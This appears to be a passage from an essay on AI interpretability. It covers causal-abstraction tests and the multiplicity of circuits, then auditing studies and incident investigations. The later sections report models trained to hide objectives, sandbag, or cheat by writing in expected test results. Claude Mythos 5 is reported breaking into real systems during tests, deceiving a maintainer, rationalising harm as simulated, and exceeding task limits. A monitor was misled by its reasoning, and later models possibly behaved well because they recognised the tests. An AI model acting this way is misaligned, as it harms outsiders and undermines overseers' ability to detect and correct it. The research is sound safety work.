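We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into a state of the algorithm, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. Both procedures must give the same state.

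Their example comes from a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The child sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs are alike in matching or not matching. Two circles and two stars count as alike, and so do a circle with a square and a cat with a dog. A circuit of three "equal" gates solves the task for inputs of 0 and 1:

*B*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

*B*₂ = 1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄, otherwise 0

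*C* = 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, otherwise 0

Geiger and colleagues also give the weights of a small network that realises this circuit. Its first hidden layer has two units for each pair of inputs:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁)

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄) and *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃)

Write *p* for *h*₁ + *h*₂, the size of the difference within the first pair, and *q* for *h*₃ + *h*₄, the size of the difference within the second. The four units of the next layer compute max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The output unit combines them with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

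*y* = max(0, max(0, *p* − *q*) + max(0, *q* − *p*) − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*)

To translate the network's states, we read *B*₁ as 1 if *h*₁ and *h*₂ are equal, *B*₂ as 1 if *h*₃ and *h*₄ are equal, and *C* as 1 if *y* is 0. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden layer. The table shows two ordinary runs and one intervention:

| Input | *h*₁, *h*₂ | *h*₃, *h*₄ | *y* | Network's answer | Circuit: *B*₁, *B*₂, *C* |
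|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 1), with *h*₁ and *h*₂ taken from (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the last row, the network receives an input whose first pair doesn't match, but we set its first two hidden units to the values they would have for a matching pair. This changes its answer from 0 to 1. The circuit's answer changes in the same way if we replace *B*₁ with its value from the other input. The negative weights matter when neither pair matches. For (1, 0, 1, 0), both *p* and *q* are 1, so the output unit's sum is −1.98, *y* is 0 and the answer is correctly 1.

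Now consider a second circuit:

*D*₁ = 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂, otherwise 0

*D*₂ = the answer to the whole task, computed from all four inputs in one step

*C* = *D*₂

This circuit compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result. Yet we can translate its states into those of the first circuit without losing any information. We set *B*₁ to *D*₁, and we set *B*₂ to 1 if *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal and to 0 otherwise. This works because *D*₂ records whether the two comparisons agree, so *D*₂ and the first comparison together determine the second.

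We can also translate interventions, but awkwardly. To imitate setting *B*₁ to 1, we have to set *D*₁ to 1 and also replace the rule for *D*₂ with "1 if *A*₃ = *A*₄". If we change *D*₁ alone, the answer stays the same. So if we can choose translations freely enough, the second circuit implements the first, even though the answer depends on a separate comparison of the first pair in only one of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning? (2026)* makes the related point that an exact match under interventions doesn't show where the detailed model represents each variable.

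Some translation seems necessary for trained networks, so the dispute is about which translations to allow. In an earlier study, Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the matching task and found no groups of neurons that corresponded to *B*₁ and *B*₂. They found the two variables only after rotating the space of activations, which means measuring the same activity along new axes.

### Any algorithm in any network

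The swap in the table is an *interchange intervention*, the standard test for such claims. Researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly hold a variable with those from another input, and let the network finish. They do the same with the algorithm's variable and compare the outputs. *Interchange intervention accuracy* measures how often the two agree:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

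Since a variable may involve many neurons, researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers. One block of the list stands for the variable. They swap that block with the one from another input and convert the list back into activations. They keep the network's weights fixed and train the map so that the network's output after a swap matches the algorithm's prediction.

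Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with perfect accuracy on swaps, under five assumptions:

| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable | True of texts and digital images |
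| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certain for a transformer with random weights, apart from rounding |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order | Likely for large networks and most reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | True of most networks that people want to explain |

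Roughly, the theorem holds because the input can be recovered from the activations. A complicated enough map can therefore use the input to compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, then set activations that make the network give the same output. Constructing such a map requires perfect knowledge of the network, and the paper compares it to extreme overfitting.

In experiments, flexible maps succeeded even with networks that couldn't do the task. With linear maps, the variables in the matching task had seemed to become hard to find in the third layer of a small network, but flexible maps scored nearly perfectly in every layer. In an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible maps scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. All maps scored about 50% with one algorithm, which copies the first input and does everything else in a single step. The researchers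 suspect that even their flexible maps weren't powerful enough for it.

The researchers also tested language models from the Pythia family on a task where the model has to work out who receives an object. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm uses a variable to record which of the two people is giving, then answers with the other one. Only the two larger models learned this task, but flexible maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of all four sizes. A randomly initialised model has learned nothing about the task, so the map must have learned it instead.

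### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found many rival explanations without such flexible maps. They trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for an exhaustive search.

One common way to explain a network is to find a *circuit*, a part of the network that gives the right answers on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that made no mistakes. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Another approach is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables when activations are swapped between inputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

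The number of circuit interpretations grew with the size of the network, from a median of 38 for networks with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. No network had exactly one. Many of these interpretations may differ only trivially, such as by a harmless extra connection, but preferring the sparsest circuit didn't narrow them to one either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks (2026)* likewise notes that a network can be aligned with the same simpler model in several ways.

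These results do not affect every claim at the logical level. Exclusive-or can be written as "(A or B) and not (A and B)" or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)", and Méloux and colleagues list 56 such formulas up to a certain complexity. The formulas differ as procedures but agree on which inputs lead to which output, so the network has one logic in that sense. Proofs about sufficient reasons for a loan decision are also unaffected, because they depend only on how inputs map to outputs. But a claim that an inner neuron stands for "A or B" depends on an alignment, and a rival alignment may give the neuron a different meaning.

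In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended the search to GPT-2, an old but real language model. They used the same kind of task with two names. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and each always ranks the right name above the other when the researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero. The circuits share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that occur in either. Twenty searches of this kind yielded circuits with 99.6% accuracy on average, but only 11 connections occurred in all of them.

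The researchers conclude that a circuit is one of many valid ways a model can carry out a task. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such alternatives must exist. A large network has so many subsets of connections that very different ones will add up to almost the same output, and a small difference in output doesn't change which name the model ranks higher.

However, the circuits seem less independent than their small overlap suggests. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, 93% of the second remained, yet accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. The second circuit can do the task when the rest of the model is inactive, but it didn't make up for the loss of the first when the rest was active.

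Some connections were also hard to replace. Three of them, forming a path from the input to the output, did the task with 86.7% accuracy on their own. When the researchers excluded all three from the search, they found no good circuit for the whole task. They did find good circuits for each of its two sentence patterns separately, so the task may actually be two separate tasks.

The result also depends on how much of the model's behavior a circuit must reproduce. Using another search method, researchers required circuits to reproduce the model's full range of predictions, not just its choice between two names. The smallest overlap between any two circuits then rose from 6% to 34%. A narrow task can be done in many ways, so the number of circuits found for it partly reflects how narrow the task is.

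### Allowing only simple maps

If complicated maps can find anything, one remedy is to allow only simple ones. Most researchers use linear maps, which only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the products. A network's later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract, so a linear map is less likely to perform computation that the network doesn't. The Pythia experiments support this. As the largest model learned the name task, the scores of linear maps rose along with its accuracy, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start.

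But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also produce false matches. A simplified version of its example uses two numbers, *n* and *g*. The model uses *n* to choose the next verb, which is "is" if *n* is negative and "are" if it is positive. The number *g* records the subject's gender, and nothing in the model uses it. For "the man", both numbers are −1. For "the woman", *g* is 1 and *n* is −1. If we copy the woman's *g* into the run about the man and leave *n* alone, the verb is still "is", as it should be.

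A linear map can also describe the same state by *g* and *n* − 2*g*. For "the man", the second quantity is −1 + 2 = 1. If we copy the woman's *g* and hold *n* − 2*g* at 1, *n* has to become 3, and the model writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control whether the verb is plural only because the map ties *g*, which doesn't affect the verb, to *n*, which does. The researchers call such a false variable a "parasite feature". They prove that linear maps can create one whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter assumptions, the same holds for rotations.

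They found a map of this kind in Pythia-1B that made gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. That result is implausible, but they found a more plausible case in Llama-3.1-8B, where the supposed variable was the carried 1 in addition. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If the model stores the carry, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations didn't do this, but slightly more flexible linear maps did, which looks like evidence that the model stores a carry.

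The researchers then removed the two directions that the map relied on. Accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random directions left it at 99.1%. If the model needed this carry, it should have got many more sums wrong. But other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss, or the model may store a carry in another form. Still, the result fits the account that Llama adds by rotation, which doesn't need a carry.

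The paper also suggests a way to recognise false variables by comparing the direction that separates singular from plural subjects with the direction that changes the verb. The two lined up in ordinary subject-verb agreement but were at right angles in the false cases. Restricting the maps is a sensible precaution, but a high score with a linear map is not enough to show that the network uses the variable.

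### Demanding predictions

Geiger and colleagues accept that even a very complicated map shows implementation in a minimal sense, because it lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen, so a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by using the three-gate procedure, she should also solve it with up and down arrows, provided she can tell them apart, and if she fails, the explanation was too general.

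The flexible maps do badly by this standard. In the 2025 study, they failed to generalise to names that hadn't occurred in their training. Linear maps have done better in work that Geiger and colleagues describe. Jing Huang and colleagues found that locating a causal variable in a model helped predict whether the model would correctly answer unfamiliar versions of a question, such as a question about prices that used another currency.

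We also have a reason to prefer a simple algorithm that fits imperfectly if we want to predict what a network will do. Suppose a network solves the matching task for every input pair except one. We could add this exception to the algorithm so that it fits the network perfectly, but then the network would never count as making a mistake. If we keep the simple algorithm, we can explain the wrong answer by saying that the network wrongly represents that pair as matching. The simple algorithm will probably also help us predict new cases better.

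However, predicting outputs can't distinguish the two circuits, because they give the same answer for every input. Their behavior differs only when someone interferes with their parts. If someone fixes the result of the first comparison at 1, the first circuit gives the wrong answer whenever the first pair doesn't match, but the second circuit still answers correctly.

### Whether hard tasks leave only one solution

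Another reply is that the small examples are misleading because their tasks are easy. There are many ways to compute exclusive-or, but perhaps very few ways to recognise thousands of kinds of object with a limited number of units. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of this idea in *Contravariance Theory*, with theorems about two networks that solve the same task.

The first theorem assumes that linear maps (with added constants) can convert one network's activations into the other's in two neighbouring layers. It concludes that many individual units in the earlier layer must also match, apart from their order and scale. The reason is that each unit's function has a bend, such as the point where max(0, *z*) starts to rise. If later units depend on that bend, a linear map can't remove it, so the bends in the two networks have to line up. Let *d* be the number of units in the first network's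 layer and *m* the smallest number of bends that the task requires there. Then

share of matching units ≥ *m*/*d*

For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task requires 80 bends, at least 80% of the units have a partner in the other network. The ratio *m*/*d* also measures how hard the task is for a network of that size.

The second theorem assumes a match only between the last layers, and shows that the match extends backwards, layer by layer. It requires networks without redundant units and excludes some exceptional combinations of weights. These would have probability zero if all weights were equally likely, but training doesn't choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi leave it to future work to check whether real networks meet these conditions.

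The small exclusive-or experiments fit the theory fairly well. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained a network on several logic gates at once, though the decline levelled off after four gates. They found more explanations in larger networks, which had more units than the task needed. Small transformers learned modular addition by either the "Clock" or the "Pizza" procedure, so one task can have two learned solutions, but modular addition may be too easy for this result to count against the theory.

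Even if the theory is right that two networks will have similar units, it doesn't follow that those units carry out only one algorithm. If two networks were exact copies, any misleading alignment that worked for one would also work for the other. Hard tasks could make an explanation of one model more likely to apply to the next, which would be very useful, but researchers would still need another way to tell whether the explanation was right.

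### A result that would settle the matter

A decisive test would compare algorithms that give the same outputs but differ inside, as the two circuits do. Researchers could fit an equally simple alignment map for each algorithm on one set of inputs and then fix the maps. They would then test how well each algorithm predicts the effects of swaps on new inputs and the damage from removing each supposed variable. To check the method, they could apply it to an untrained network, where every algorithm should fail, and to the hand-built network, where it should select the three-gate circuit.

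If one algorithm kept predicting correctly while its rivals did no better than chance, it would be fair to say that the network carries out that algorithm, at least for that task and at that level of detail. If two incompatible algorithms passed every check equally well, there would be no good reason to call either the network's algorithm, though each could still be a useful summary of the network's behaviour.

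Llama's addition offers a partial test. The carry passed the swap test but failed the removal test. The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified did better, since the model got most sums wrong without them. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons to add, but weaker evidence that they add by rotation, because the experiments didn't compare rotation with an equally simple alternative.

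## Which level helps to find and correct a fault?

When a model misbehaves, an engineer needs to find the cause, judge whether the fault will recur and choose a change that removes it. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and fail at another. For example, probes found the true count inside Qwen, but the attempted repair did more harm than good. No study of the model's beliefs would have explained the Thai greetings in Claude's answers, because they came from a server setting.

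Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a fault and see who can find it, and from investigations of unintended misbehavior in models.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was to do whatever the scoring programs used in training would rate highly, even by mistake. This is the model that adds chocolate to every recipe. Four teams who knew nothing about its training then looked for anything wrong with it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three teams found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

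The successful teams' clues came from several sources. Unusual prompts revealed what the model did, which is a computational-level finding. Sparse autoencoders revealed concepts active inside it, which is on the border between algorithm and implementation. The training data contained documents about the scoring programs' mistakes. This evidence belongs to no level of the finished system because it concerns how the system was formed. Since the teams with access to the weights also had the data, their success doesn't show that looking inside a model is better than prompting it.

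In another 2025 experiment, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Behavioural methods are weak here because a model that hides an ability behaves much like one that lacks it.

### Comparing methods on 56 models

People who have learned the answer can't play such a game again, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent and built many more models for it to examine. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering every user or praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents that described it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to confess. All the combinations made 56 models.

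The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a plain text; a helper model supplies varied texts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of a conversation; a helper supplies varied prompts | 53.2% |
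| The agent chooses how the model's answer begins; a helper supplies varied prompts and openings | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Activations shifted in a direction meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural, and a helper model ran each of them. Without the helper, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the model continue plain texts, it never did. The advantage therefore came from trying many varied inputs, and a comparable helper for the internal tools might have narrowed the gap between the two kinds of tool.

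The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools did slightly worse than chat alone. Shifting activations towards honesty did harm because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

Internal tools helped the agent find some behaviours but not others. Some models were sceptical about AI regulation, but only when someone discussed specific laws. In one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with sparse autoencoders, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. Activation oracles raised this to 14, and two of the behavioural tools with helpers raised it to 15. No internal tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. However,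 when that model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The agent sometimes had a correct clue and still missed the fault. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was close to the answer, but the agent asked general questions about coding and did not find it. The agent also misread behavioural evidence. Summaries of one model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, which the agent mistook for a wish to please the user.

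*AuditBench* tests only what a model does, so it favours methods that observe behaviour. Finding the motive behind many behaviours is a different task. In an experiment on that task, using the model with the chocolate habit, natural language autoencoders helped an automated auditor more than other tools did. Neither experiment required repairing the model.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow retraining changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural fault may be more spread out. Average success across the tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending only on how the researchers had trained the models, and nobody knows which training method best resembles the way natural faults arise. The agent also knew that there was a fault to find.

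### An explanation by belief, and its withdrawal

In the summer of 2026, several companies and a government institute discovered that AI models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In each test, a Claude model had to retrieve a piece of information from a simulated network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed.

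In July, Anthropic first gave an intentional explanation: Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Claude had repeatedly called them simulated in its written reasoning. In September, the company withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's statements alone.

One reason was that Mythos 5 read the same evidence differently out of context. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% of them as signs of the real internet. The model could read the evidence correctly, so ignorance was a poor explanation of its failure to do so at the time.

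The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had grown.

### How a replay tests an explanation by beliefs

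Researchers replay an incident by cutting off the transcript at a chosen point, changing some of the information before it and letting the model continue, usually many times. Suppose Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its targets were simulated, and would have left real ones alone. Evidence that the targets are real should then change that belief, and therefore what the model does.

Researchers need to measure both the model's statements and its actions. If both change, the explanation has passed a test it could have failed. If the statements change but the actions stay the same, the attack didn't depend on the belief the model stated. If neither changes, the model may have overlooked the new evidence, and the replay reveals little about why it acted.

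The second result comes from Mythos 5. When the model was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic's researchers added technical signs that the systems were real. These signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the systems might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without them. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

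Replays of the other incidents show that the method can also support an explanation by beliefs:

| Model | Explanation under test | Information changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It took its target to be simulated | Added a record of a long-established business | Acted against the target in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It thought it had permission | Added a notice on the target system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
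| Claude Opus 4.7 | It thought it had permission | Added a note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| An internal research model | It took its targets to be simulated | Replaced a real company's name with a fictitious one | Backed off in 0% of replays, compared with 5.5% before |
| An internal research model | It took its targets to be simulated | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | Backed off in 100% |

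Opus 4.7's statements agree with its replays. When the researchers asked, it said that the target was a real company in 89% of answers, and that it had permission to access it in 75%. An engineer who assumed that all three models had made the same mistake would have added signs to Opus 4.7's tests that the target was real, and this would have had no effect.

The evidence about permission is still weaker than it looks. A notice that forbids access gives information, but it is also close to an instruction, so a model might obey it without having held any belief about permission. A better test would change the information about permission without forbidding anything, for instance by adding a document showing that the company had no agreement with the organisers.

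Even a clear failure in a replay refutes only one intentional explanation. An observer following Newell could still say that Mythos 5 suspected its targets were real and wanted to finish the task more than it wanted to avoid harm. Anthropic's revised account is of this kind, attributing the conduct to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

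Internal methods could in principle show whether the model's statements were sincere. In 234 of Mythos 5's actions, its reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated. For 44 of these, natural language autoencoders produced descriptions suggesting that the environment was real. These descriptions can contain made-up content, so Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### The British replays

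The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July 2026 during tests that deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute's researchers could not yet tell in August to what extent the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

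They returned to this in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Models that work on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited this summary just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about its situation.

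After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every replay the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The answers and the actions came from separate continuations of the same history, so they need not reflect the same belief. When asked about harm, a model may weigh evidence that it doesn't consider while working. In 43 to 89% of the replays in which a model attacked, depending on the model, it never considered in its written reasoning whether real people might be harmed. An engineer who relied on a model's answers to such questions would have predicted its actions badly. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in cases where they would have called the attack harmful, although this result depends partly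 on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

Anthropic's replays seem to disagree with the British results on one point. When Anthropic's researchers added a single line stating that a system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always dropped its original plan, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic's line was in the latest result the model had received, while the British edits were in a long summary that also contained statements suggesting the opposite.

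Another of Anthropic's experiments supports this. A reminder to leave all other systems alone stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since. This difference helps predict when the fault will recur, and it has more to do with how the model processes its history than with what it believes. The replays don't show which steps inside the network weaken an instruction's effect.

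### Motive or habit

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments and counted how often models used them when asked about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, and inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the test. But a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than any other model tested, including less capable ones, and all of its invalid arguments supported the conclusion that would let it carry on.

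A habit from training could produce the same one-sided errors. Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks are simulations, so its models may tend to assume a simulation when they are unsure. The two explanations call for different repairs, since weakening a motive to finish no matter what requires rewarding the model for stopping, while correcting a habit of assuming simulation requires training that includes realistic cases.

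Copies of Mythos 5 judged most of the evidence correctly out of context. This is evidence against a simple habit of calling surroundings simulated, because such a habit should have affected those copies too. A more decisive test would give a model a task that it may continue only if its surroundings are real. A motivated reasoner should then argue that they are real, while a model with the habit should still call them simulated.

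### From explanation to repair

Records of what the models did first revealed the incidents. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, eventually covering about 481 million. By contrast, a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning as well as its actions would have flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the figure rose to about 50%.

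The surest and simplest repair was to cut the tests off from the internet, as had been intended. Anthropic believes this would have prevented all of its incidents. Engineers can make that change without knowing anything about the model's beliefs, but it protects only the systems where they make it.

To change the model itself, Anthropic looked for a cause in training. It found cases in which Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were simulated, mostly in computer tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. But these cases made up only about 0.025% of training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so they are unlikely to be the whole cause.

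A decision about the training tasks gave a better clue. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with some impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released another version, trained without them, because employees found it more usable. The researchers later went back to a checkpoint halfway through training and continued from there with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the average score fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released model scored about 4.1. This is the best evidence in either investigation that an explanation guided a repair. The explanation was intentional, since it described a model that argues its way past limits in order to finish. The researchers made the repair by changing the training and did not have to find the neurons responsible.

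This description also led the researchers to look for the fault in other kinds of work, because if Mythos 5 is reckless in pursuit of a task, it should overstep limits there too. Anthropic tested it on software and data tasks that it couldn't complete within the limits set for them, and it tried to get past those limits in about 60% of runs. The July explanation, a mistake about simulated targets in security exercises, would have given the researchers little reason to run that test.

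It is less clear that later models are free of the fault. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises, in which Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that they were in a test of their conduct, which may be why they behaved well. Their behaviour in the exercises can't show whether the fault is gone, because a repaired model and one that recognises the test would act alike. An explanation in terms of internal states could help where more testing of the same kind could not, if researchers could find the suspicion in a model's activations, suppress it and run the exercises again.

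## What trust and legal accountability require of an explanation

An engineer can test an explanation of a fault by changing the model and seeing whether the fault goes away. A doctor deciding whether to follow a program's diagnosis can't do this, and neither can someone whose loan application a program has rejected. They usually have to judge the program by what its makers or owners tell them.

Making people trust a system differs from helping them trust it only when they should. Trust is a person's confidence in a system, and it is warranted if the system is reliable for the decision at hand. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, also distinguish trust from reliance, which they define as practical dependence on a system because its outputs have proved consistent and people can check them. A hospital can rely in this sense on a well-tested program that nobody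 there understands, while a patient may trust an untested program because its explanations are confidently worded.

Explaining a decision is also different from justifying it. Suppose a program refuses a loan because the applicant's surname comes late in the alphabet. That reason explains the refusal but doesn't justify it. There might be good grounds for refusing the same applicant, such as repayments they couldn't afford, but those grounds wouldn't explain what the program did.

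### Whether explanations lead people to rely on the right advice

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from an initial 1,305. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and its users' trust, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in explainability therefore account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust (0.196 squared). Atf and Lewis call the correlation both "moderate" and "weak", but "weak" fits the scale they use.

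The results behind the average also differ widely, and about 78% of that variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. In one project that Atf and Lewis describe, residents of Vienna tried a carbon footprint calculator. They appreciated its detailed explanations but trusted it mostly because researchers, not a company, had made it.

Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis doesn't show whether the trust was warranted. A higher correlation between explanation and trust wouldn't necessarily have been better, because a good explanation of a bad program should make people trust it less. If half the programs in a set of studies were unreliable, ideal explanations might produce no correlation at all.

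More trust is not enough. Suppose a program gives correct advice in 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a loan officer either follows the advice or does the opposite.

| What the officer receives | Follows correct advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice without an explanation | 70% | 70% | 62 |
| An explanation that only raises trust | 85% | 85% | 71 |
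| An explanation that helps the officer spot mistakes | 85% | 30% | 82 |

The explanation that only raises trust improves the officer's results, but an order to always follow the program would also improve them, to 80 correct decisions. Only the last explanation helps the officer and the program together make more correct decisions than the program would alone. If the program were right in just 40 cases, raising trust would reduce the officer's correct decisions from 46 to 43.

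An empty reason can be persuasive. In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person asking had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if told that the person was in a rush, and 93% if told only that the person had to make copies. With 20 pages, the empty reason no longer helped. In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested empty explanations in a program that recommended food. These produced about as much trust as real explanations, but the study had only 30 participants, so this is weak evidence. It is still a good reason for researchers to compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none.

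Experiments on reliance have often found the pattern in the middle row of the table. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from AI. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with 308 people who used a language model to answer questions. But participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

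Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that people followed an AI's wrong solutions to difficult mazes less often when the explanation made the solution easy to verify. A list of influential features helps only people who already know which features should matter. Valerie Chen and colleagues found the same year that such lists increased reliance on wrong advice, while showing similar past cases led to better decisions.

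These experiments don't compare stated reasons with an account of a network's mechanism, so they can't show which is better for users. But users can often check a source, while few could check a mechanism against anything they know. Afroogh and colleagues propose that qualified experts test a system's outputs instead of explaining them to users afterwards. They also cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems, which found that explanations helped people most when they could interact with the system and adapt it, and that few systems allowed this.

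### What the European Court asked for in the Dun & Bradstreet case

People affected by a decision need an explanation for another purpose, to contest it. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet that CK was not creditworthy.

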